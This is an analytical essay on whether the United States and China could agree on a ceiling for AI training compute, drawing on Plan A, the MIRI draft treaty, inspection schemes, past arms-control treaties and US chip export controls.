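How long a reaction would take depends partly on the inspections. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project contrasts monthly visits by auditors with research logs that appear online in real time. With monthly visits, the larger fleet could do almost the whole run between visits. A power meter in an inspected data centre might detect a large run within a day, but governments would then have to agree on what the reading meant and decide what to do.

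No one seems to have measured how long detection and response take together. If detection took 30 days and the response another 60, then by the time the response came, the larger fleet would have been finished for two months and the smaller one would be less than a third of the way through.

The 29-day estimate assumes that the United States can use all its chips as one machine. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone would need about eight months. If the real US and Chinese fleets are closer to 14 million and 2.8 million, the run would take the United States 21 days and China 103, leaving the United States 82 days to react instead of 261.

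More chips would shorten the warning further. After three years of 2.6-fold annual growth, the larger fleet in the example could do the run in under two days and the smaller in about 17. The United States would then have only about two weeks to notice a Chinese breakout and start its own run. A ceiling that lets chips accumulate would therefore eventually expose both countries to a sudden breakout, rather than only China as at the start.

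For China, the agreement would last only as long as the United States wanted it to. Agreements between rivals often don't last. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which the parties suspended in 2023 and let expire in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Signing would not create the danger, since without a ceiling the United States could do the larger run whenever it liked. But China would give up a lot if it slowed its chip building or opened its data centres in return for a promise that the United States could abandon in a month. China would probably refuse any limit on its own chips while the gap was this wide, or insist on some way to stop an American breakout directly.

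### How Plan A would make leaving harder

Plan A is a recommendation that tries to provide that. According to the AI Futures Project, it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Both governments would first declare where their AI chips are. They would also move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side could audit, and let chip factories supply only licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI ability together.

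Companies would also have to publish their research as they did it, including how they trained their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Rival companies and foreign governments could read this research and raise the alarm. Kokotajlo thinks this would expose a dangerous project about as fast as anything could.

The last part is "mutually assured compute destruction", a name taken from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Plan A builds this threat into the hardware. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also put its new data centres abroad, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. American ones might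 go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

The threat covers only data centres built after the deal. If the deal failed, each country would fall back roughly to the chips it started with, which would remove most of the dry tinder. Forethought gives the effect on each country's share of world compute:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
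| After mutual destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China would go from a little more than half the American amount to a tenth of it.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a rival's data centres even after clear cheating. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from striking because the other would strike in return, and here the same fear would protect the cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China retaliated, China would lose its own new data centres too, and on the shares above it would end up further behind than before. A country that kept its chip factories and robots could rebuild, so the plan makes the factories and robots destructible too, and by then they would make up much of the economy.

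Kokotajlo replies that the heavy loss is intentional. If governments had little to lose from destruction, they would threaten it over tariffs and other ordinary disputes. It should be worth carrying out only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to gain control over everyone else. Kokotajlo accepts that a government might race ahead anyway, and that its rivals might not be frightened enough to carry out their threat. In that case, he argues, the rivals would have judged the danger to be fairly low, and the world would still have had several slower years to prepare. This is a fair defence of Plan A compared with an unrestricted race, but it does little to help a Chinese leader judge whether the ceiling will hold.

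False alarms are a different danger. Radar can detect missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts to recognise a dangerous AI project, and experts disagree. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this makes the threat less credible against real cheating and more likely to be carried out for some other reason, such as an unstable president's decision. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that valuable, exposed data centres encourage governments to act first. A nuclear submarine can survive an attack and strike back later, so its owner can wait. But a government that expected to lose its data centres soon would be tempted to use them while it could, or to attack the other side's.

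Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make retaliation more certain, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

The AI Futures Project also worries most about ambiguity, but it fears the opposite mistake, that regulators will approve something dangerous. It hopes public logs would help, since rival companies would have a motive to point out each other's risks. The plan has little detail on how the two governments would settle a disagreement short of destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators want banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they reach a deal. The critique compares this to scheduling regular Cuban missile crises. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated adding more structure, would welcome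 a better procedure, and thinks even this loose arrangement is better than none.

The two economies might also depend on AI to different degrees. According to the critique, if the American economy relied on it more, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' compute. By Forethought's figures, however, the United States would keep ten times as many chips as China afterwards, which would favour the United States. The net effect would depend on how much each economy had come to rely on the new data centres, which nobody can know before signing. Kokotajlo argues that cost will deter reckless use, but this holds only if the cost is high for both sides.

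Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Given that risk, the simplest protection may be to build fewer chips. Forethought leans towards freezing chip production at first and letting software improve slowly. In the two-fleet example, breakout would still get faster as methods improved, but fleet growth would no longer speed it up. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, whereas governments can destroy a data centre. More chips would also let developers use safer methods that need ten times as much compute.

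### Publishing research or restricting it

Plan A makes research public, while MIRI's researchers want governments to restrict it. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that a halt of more than a few months would need limits on research that makes AI more capable or helps developers train across many small sites, or the threshold would become less effective over time.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including whistleblower protection, interviews with researchers, and inspectors who work full time inside AI companies, as they have in American nuclear plants since 1978. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections, though no country has ever requested one.

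Small experiments would be the ceiling's weak point. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and about half of Barnett's 36 methods needed eight or fewer. But a method also has to be tested at large scale, and the people who can advance the frontier probably number in the tens of thousands. A legal ban would deter most of them. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Deterring researchers would matter much less once AI systems could do the research, since anyone with enough chips could copy those systems.

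Publication would help China more than the United States, because American companies have more secrets to give away. Forethought expects that under Plan A China would catch up in algorithms and nearly catch up in chips, and would be in a much stronger position if a race resumed. Restrictions would let American companies keep what they already know and would slow Chinese developers, who have relied on better methods to make up for having fewer chips.

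Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement debated a risk of restrictions shared by two governments. If officials from both countries were stationed in each other's laboratories and someone found a very efficient method, both governments would know about it and could secretly use it. Kokotajlo was open to tighter limits on what researchers may share, but worried that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

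### What inspection would expose

An inspector in an American AI company could see training code, data and plans for the next model. These are worth more than their Chinese equivalents because American models are better, and the private companies that own them would fight to keep them secret. One of Scher's proposals would reduce the exposure by having an AI system read the company's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke a rule. Inspectors would still need to know that the system had read all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

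China would have the most to lose from a chip count. American companies bought their chips legally and can show the records. A full Chinese declaration would include several hundred thousand smuggled chips, perhaps more than a million, and tracing them would reveal who supplied them and by what route. The United States could then close those routes, whether or not the agreement survived. American planners would also learn from a low count how little China could do in a breakout, which Beijing may prefer to leave uncertain.

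Smuggled chips also weaken the estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of the total, because those chips are the most likely to lack honest sales records. If China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5% of them, the 42,000 hidden chips would take almost two years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If China instead hid all of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled through 2025, and could gather them in one place, the same run would take 44 days.

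Kokotajlo expects any hidden project to fall behind the open ones, which would have far more chips. That reasoning holds in Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing. Under a fixed ceiling, the open projects' training runs would stop growing, and a hidden project could train the largest model in the world just by exceeding the limit.

Barnett warns that both governments might refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Inspectors would learn things there unrelated to AI training, and each side would suspect the other of sending spies. Friedman thinks China is particularly badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work, because the Communist Party accepts few outside limits on its power.

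China would have to reveal its chips at the start, before it knew whether the United States would keep its word, while American companies would go on revealing their methods for as long as the inspections lasted.

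## Terms that would keep or give up the lead

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement cedes the American technological lead in AI. They list this among its drawbacks, along with the loss of useful AI and the risk that inspections leak secrets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. The admission is only partly right, because the draft stops American companies from extending their lead in models but lets them keep using their current models and leaves most American chips running. Other terms could divide the advantage very differently under the same ceiling.

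Neither government has published a negotiating position on a ceiling, so any account of their demands is partly inferred from their interests and from what people on each side have said about chips.

### The level of the ceiling and the models above it

American negotiators would want a ceiling no lower than the largest training run their companies have done, which on public estimates is Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company has secretly done a larger run, they would want a higher ceiling. China would want a level its biggest clusters could reach. A ceiling at Grok 4's level comes fairly close to satisfying both. At the speed assumed in the two-fleet example, Huawei's site at Horinger would need about six months for such a run today, and about three and a half with the chips Epoch AI expects it to have by early 2028. American companies would lose only the larger runs they had planned, although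 those runs would have provided part of any future lead.

Under a much lower ceiling, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, the clause on existing models matters more than the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number above 10²⁵ at about 30. The draft lets people keep running all of them and prohibits only heavy further training, because anyone can download many of these models and no government could recall the copies. But the best American models run on their owners' servers, and the owners could switch them off. The draft could require this, and its choice to leave those models in use favours the United States.

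The privilege would fade as methods improved. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so after another sixfold gain in efficiency, a model trained under a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling could reach that level of ability. At a threefold gain a year, this would take about 19 months. Matching the stronger American models released since then would take longer. The draft's limits on research are meant to slow such gains as much as possible.

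China could ask the United States to shut down its closed models above the ceiling, but American companies would refuse because most of their revenue comes from those models. China could more realistically ask to catch up with one inspected training run, as large as the largest American run before the agreement. The United States would lose its lead in training compute, but no company would have to shut down a model. However, this would allow the training of one more very large model under an agreement meant to prevent them.

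China would also have a safety argument for restricting American models. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models partly because, as of August 2025, none seemed clearly able to speed up work on superintelligence just by running. They say that if such a model existed, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. American companies have since released several stronger generations, so China could make this argument sincerely or to weaken the United States, and it would be hard to tell which.

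### Access to the best models, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The MIRI draft lets the coalition's officials test a model, but other countries may use it only if its owner agrees. The United States would want to keep that rule. China would want guaranteed access, because American companies could otherwise refuse Chinese customers while the ceiling stopped China from training an equivalent model.

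Scher and Thiergart describe one possible compromise in a scenario where an American system can do almost all remote work and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, and China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Older models would be valuable to China in that scenario because the gap is so large. Today the gap is roughly four to eight months, so China's own models may already be about as good as the previous American generation.

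Access to the newest models would be worth more to China, but Chinese developers could distil them, and a contract forbidding this would be hard to enforce.

Plan A would share methods through published research instead of sharing models. It would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China would give up a way of winning users abroad in return for learning how American companies train their models. That may be a good trade for China if it can get the chips to use what it learns.

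The best-known bargain of this kind is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.

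A training agreement could use a cut-off date in the same way, letting countries keep any model above the ceiling that they had trained before it. The comparison fails in at least three places:

- **Who gets the privilege.** Both superpowers of the 1960s were on the privileged side of the NPT's date. If an AI agreement set the line just below the best American models, it would leave out the one country whose consent it most needed. China objected to the NPT as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, although the treaty already counted it among the five.
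- **What the others receive.** Reactor fuel is usually enriched to below 5%, and weapons need about 90%, so a country can have nuclear power without having a bomb. No similar gap separates a civilian model from a military one. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them.
- **How long it lasts.** A warhead from 1970 would still destroy a city. A privileged AI model loses its value as smaller ones catch up, which makes the privilege easier for the other side to accept.

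The NPT is a better guide to how the United States and China might treat everyone else. Both have models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so an agreement that gave privileges to countries past that level by a set date would favor both. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country is probably a couple of years behind, and they would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a similar agreement on chips and concedes that critics could call it unfair, as they do the NPT. Its response is that American export controls already affect the whole world market and will stay for the foreseeable future. That might persuade a small country with no influence over the controls, but China would want to negotiate the controls themselves.

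Plan A offers other countries more, by giving them a share of compute if they join. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. The United States would then lose some of its advantage over its allies as well as over China.

### Equal limits, fixed ratios and the Washington Naval Treaty

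An equal ceiling on each training run doesn't limit how many chips a country may own. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary (2025), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed using export policy to hold China's total compute, including chips made in China, to 10% of America's. He proposed no limit for the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, suggests a ratio slightly more generous to China, with an American advantage of eight or nine to one.

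China would ask for equality, at least in principle. Its action plan on AI governance stresses sovereignty, fairness and open cooperation, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai criticizes American chip rules for drawing scattered, low-end demand around the world into a US regulatory network. Many in China would see a treaty with a ten-to-one ratio as committing China to that same network.

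A government willing to accept a ratio would still have to agree on the starting point. AI Frontiers puts the present ratio between 9:1 and 12:1. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* gives US and Chinese shares of 74% and 14% for mid-2025, which is 5.3:1. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents. If the true ratio is 12:1, a 10:1 rule would let China add about 20% to its stock. If China has 2.8 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, the same rule would make it give up half. Updating the count each year wouldn't resolve the disagreement. AI Frontiers notes that estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000, and that any error in an annual figure would affect a whole year of decisions.

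The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal totals for different navies. It limited the total displacement of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and set a separate limit for its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share of the US limit for capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
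| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for 70%. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew Tokyo would settle for 60%, so the American delegation held out. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because the United States could easily outbuild Japan without a treaty, and a ratio at least limited the larger navy. Japan also won a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made its smaller fleet safer near home.

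The negotiators also disagreed about existing assets. The American plan would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more modern battleships and Britain built two new ones. If China were allowed a catch-up run, American companies with large runs under way could make similar claims.

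The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the competition moved to cruisers. Another treaty in 1930 allowed Japan 12 heavy cruisers and the United States 18. Many Japanese officers saw the ratios as a national humiliation, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended two years later.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaty as a warning against any binding limit on AI. It argues that the remaining members had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted, so the treaty favoured the country willing to leave. The history only partly supports this argument. For years the United States had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, and Congress authorised a navy of full treaty strength only in 1934. Japan's two years' notice also gave its rivals time to respond,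 and American shipyards went on to outbuild Japan's by a wide margin. The paper also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters reveals little about its ability. A ceiling would count FLOP, which is a better but still loose measure.

The comparison with compute fails mainly because the stocks differ. Battleships took years to build, everyone could count them, and the treaty listed by name the ones to scrap. Chip stocks more than double every year, and outsiders can only estimate China's. Japan's 60% was also worth more than it looked, because the American fleet had two oceans to cover and would have had to fight far from its bases. China would have no similar advantage, and 10% of America's compute would be a far worse ratio than the 60% that Japan's navy came to resent.

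### Limits on chip totals

The MIRI draft contains no ratio. It lets its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that allows countries to replace old chips and expand modestly. If each country could only replace what wore out, the American advantage would last as long as the agreement. Equal allowances would slowly remove it. Suppose chips last T years and wear out at an even rate. A country that starts with S₀ chips and adds a each year then has, after t years,

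**S = S₀ × (1 − t/T) + a × t**

for any t up to T. Take stocks of 14 million and 2.8 million, a life of five years, and an allowance of 2 million new H100-equivalents a year for each country. After two years the United States would have 12.4 million and China 5.7 million, or 2.2 to one. After five years they would both have 10 million. If the allowances were instead 3 million and 1.5 million, the stocks would end up at two to one. Once the original chips are gone, the starting count no longer matters, so the parties wouldn't need to agree on it.

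Annual allowances are a more promising compromise than a fixed ratio of stocks because the United States could keep most of its advantage in the early years, when it would trust China least. But China can't yet make close to 2 million H100-equivalents a year, so its allowance would be of little use unless it could buy the chips.

Both countries could also destroy the same percentage of their chips. The destruction would be easy to observe, but hidden chips would change the resulting ratio, and deeper cuts would make their effect larger. If China hid 5% of its chips and both countries destroyed 90% of what they had declared, China would keep 14.5% of its original stock, and the US-to-China ratio would fall from 5:1 to about 3.4:1.

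### SALT I and the value of what a limit leaves out

The United States could accept an equal ceiling, or even a worse limit than China's, if the agreement did not restrict its strongest advantages. It did something similar in 1972, when the SALT I interim agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
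| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Submarine missiles allowed if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |

The agreement set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several independently aimed warheads, three on the land-based Minuteman III and usually about ten on the submarine-launched Poseidon. It had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but roughly twice as many strategic warheads. It also had more heavy bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

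The advantage did not last, because by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was also deploying multiple warheads, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. American critics had disliked the unequal numbers from the start, and in 1972 Congress asked for equal limits in any future treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the Senate, set the same total for both countries, 2,400 at first and later 2,250, with a separate limit of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

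A training ceiling would leave the American advantage in inference unrestricted, as SALT I left the American advantage in warheads. SALT I suggests that leaving such an advantage alone can get a first agreement signed, and that the other side will put its effort into whatever the agreement doesn't restrict.

However, the Soviet Union could build multiple-warhead missiles with its own engineers and factories, while China's access to chips depends partly on machines and components that the United States and its allies refuse to sell. The American advantage in inference could therefore last longer than the one in warheads. The Soviet Union also had more launchers while the United States had better ones, so both governments could claim a success at home. China leads in fields such as electricity and manufacturing, which a training ceiling would not count.

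Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other after absorbing an attack, a few hundred extra missiles changed little. But extra compute stays useful for research, business and military planning, so neither the United States nor China has an obvious level at which it could stop caring about the ratio.

### Raising the ceiling

The United States would probably want to raise the ceiling early, because its companies could use the extra compute first. China would prefer to wait until its own clusters could handle training runs at the new limit. The parties could tie each increase to the smaller side's capacity, for example by allowing only runs that China's largest declared cluster could finish in six months. But China could then slow American progress by keeping its largest cluster small.

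Most of the drafts provide for lowering their thresholds as methods improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals for how often to review them, from once a year to every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets its technical body propose a change at any time, but either country can veto it, so whichever country gains from looser limits can block tighter ones. The draft's review conferences are three years apart, which is long enough for a fixed limit to become much looser in effect. The technical body's director-general could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days without both countries' consent.

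Reversing the default would help. The limit could fall by an agreed factor every year unless both governments voted to keep it. A country that wanted looser limits would then need the other's agreement.

The draft's conditions for lifting the ceiling altogether are much vaguer. They include a research field with years of success at keeping AI systems under control, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Both governments could sign the draft and still disagree about when these conditions had been met. The country that was ahead would tend to find the evidence convincing sooner.

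### Military sites and joint laboratories

The MIRI draft applies the same limits to military data centres, where neither government would welcome foreign inspectors, but allows less intrusive checks there, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues warn that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

An exemption expressed as a percentage would favour the United States. If each country could leave 2% of its chips uninspected, that would be 280,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 56,000 for China. At the speed in the two-fleet example, the American chips could do a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 103 days, while the Chinese chips would need 17 months.

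An equal number of exempt chips would be fairer, and that number could be calculated from the ceiling. About 79,000 H100-equivalents would need a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so if the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, each country could keep that many chips in uninspected military sites without being able to break the ceiling within a year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow only 79 exempt chips, so a low ceiling would leave almost no room for military secrecy. The parties would still have to make sure nobody moved chips into the exempt sites after the count.

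Civilian exemptions would also benefit some countries more than others. The MIRI draft lets its technical body approve larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, unless the United States or China objects. An exemption for vehicles would suit China, which is strong in electric cars.

Several proposals allow work above the ceiling only in a shared international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one, by Bilge, in which only a joint laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Another, by Miotti and Wasil, would give a multinational consortium the sole right to go above 10²⁴. China would want half the staff positions and full access to the results. The United States, which would probably supply most of the chips and much of the know-how, would want control in proportion to its contribution. Putting the laboratory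 in a third country could ease disagreement over its location, and each government could hold part of the finished model so that neither could run it alone. But researchers from both countries would still go home knowing how to build the next model. A joint laboratory makes sense for governments that have already stopped trying to stay ahead of each other, but governments that are still trying would also compete for control of the laboratory.

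### Votes and inspections in the MIRI draft

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, who could admit others. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The council would also set that body's budget and appoint its director-general to four-year terms.

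Equal votes would be a large concession by the United States, which has several times as many chips as China. It might instead ask for votes weighted by compute, or for seats for allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential equipment for chip factories. Weighted votes would let the United States change the rules alone, so China would never sign. Extra seats would gain it little, because under a unanimity rule its allies couldn't outvote China and would only add vetoes. Two equal votes are probably the only arrangement both countries could accept.

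Unanimity has worse effects when one member is the suspect. Under the draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole council, including the country that owns the site. Finding that a member had broken the rules would presumably need that member's vote too. A separate article lets a country act alone against dangerous AI projects as a last resort, through sabotage or even military strikes, without the unanimous consent that an inspection requires.

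Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem. The convention's council can stop a requested inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. With two members, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both agreed to cancel it, so neither country could block the other's request alone. The draft's limit of 20 such inspections a year in any one country would protect both from harassment.

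The draft also gives each country a say over the other's ordinary work. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse or demand changes. The developer must show its code and data to the technical body and may use only methods on an approved list. An American company with a secret method would have to reveal it to a body that shares what it learns with Beijing, or do without it. The United States has more chips and so would submit more runs, giving China more chances to obstruct. The parties could reduce the risk of obstruction by treating a run as approved after, say, 14 days unless an inspector named the rule it would break.

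Taiwan makes inspection harder still, because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan follows the NPT without belonging to it, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest something similar for chips. But nuclear inspectors in Taiwan don't answer to Beijing, whereas in the MIRI draft China would be one of two countries in charge of the inspectors. Taiwan would have good reason to object, and the United States could not easily ignore that objection.

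### Which terms both could accept

The most acceptable terms don't require the two governments to agree on who is ahead or by how much. They include an equal ceiling near the size of the largest existing training run, equal votes, equal inspection rights and an equal number of exempt military chips. Each gives China formal equality while leaving the United States with more chips, and inspectors could check most of them without a perfect count of either country's stock. Letting existing models stay in use could be as acceptable if China were allowed a training run to catch up, although the safety case for that run is weak.

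Other terms would mostly change what the two countries argue about. Under a fixed ratio, they would argue about counting chips. An offer of previous-generation models depends on what counts as a generation, and a promise to raise the ceiling when it is safe depends on who decides that. If they set up a joint laboratory, they would compete for control of it.

Annual chip allowances fall in between, because the two countries would argue over the numbers as much as over any ratio but wouldn't have to agree on a starting count. Of these terms, only allowances would make the two chip stocks more equal without anyone destroying chips. China would benefit only if the United States let it buy many of the chips that American rules now keep out.

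## Export controls as leverage and as obstacle

Selling China more chips would mean relaxing export controls that the United States has built up since October 2022. Supporters of the controls say the resulting chip shortage gives China a reason to accept limits on AI. Critics say the shortage convinces Beijing that American proposals on AI safety are meant to hold China back.

### Four years of changing rules

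The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes US export controls. Before 2022, the United States mostly tried to keep China a few generations behind in chips. In speeches in autumn 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, set a new aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in a few key technologies, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*. A government with that aim has little reason to accept a ceiling that China could reach.

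| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with both high speed and fast connections, and for machines that make advanced chips | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | A limit on speed, whatever the connections | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lost their main foreign suppliers |
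| January 2025 | The AI diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to most countries | BIS dropped it in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | President Trump allowed sales again in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the faster H200 | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies | In force since November 19 |

The diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). It also required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This requirement was the closest the controls have come to a training threshold, but it restricted exporting models, not training them. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule,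 and it formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026.

In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell H20s to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. A Lawfare podcast compared this to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. In December, the administration also allowed sales of the H200. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the terms: testing in the United States before export, sales to China of at most half the number sold at home, and a 25% charge. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these orders would have increased ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock by about 70%. But Beijing reportedly approves purchases only in exceptional cases, and it was still avoiding the chips in September, according to NDTV's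 *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

The November 2026 rule is the first to restrict rented chips explicitly. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using the same chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

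An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed in the two-fleet example, those chips could do 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, slightly less than training DeepSeek-V3 took. The United States has therefore come close to imposing a low training ceiling on Chinese companies that rent abroad. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from all countries under an American arms embargo, but American companies face no similar limit. The limit is loose because BIS can grant licences and a company could rent at several sites that don't share work.

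The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It tightens checks on chips that Chinese companies design and TSMC makes.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that renting access to advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might therefore narrow the rule.

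As of December 2026, China cannot legally buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the most advanced chipmaking machines. It can buy H200s if both governments approve, and its companies can still rent chips inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, calls these rentals a huge loophole and expects Chinese companies to move their computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia until BIS closes it.

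### What a shortage does to the case for a deal

A government will accept a ceiling if it expects to do better with one than without. A chip shortage makes a race less promising for China, so it should make a ceiling more attractive. This incentive is strongest when the ceiling is low, because the shortage would then limit China's training in a race but barely limit it under the agreement.

The same shortage makes the United States less interested in a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. It concludes that the United States may not need an agreement to slow its own companies. An American official who believed this would have little reason to offer China anything.

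Giving China equal access to chips would not simply remove the incentive for a deal, because American leaders would have more to fear from a race even as Chinese leaders had less.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual one. *alesziegler's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the chip controls but similarly predicts that China would accept an equal ceiling more readily than a subordinate position. The two disagree about whether pressure helps, but on either view the United States would have to offer something close to equality.

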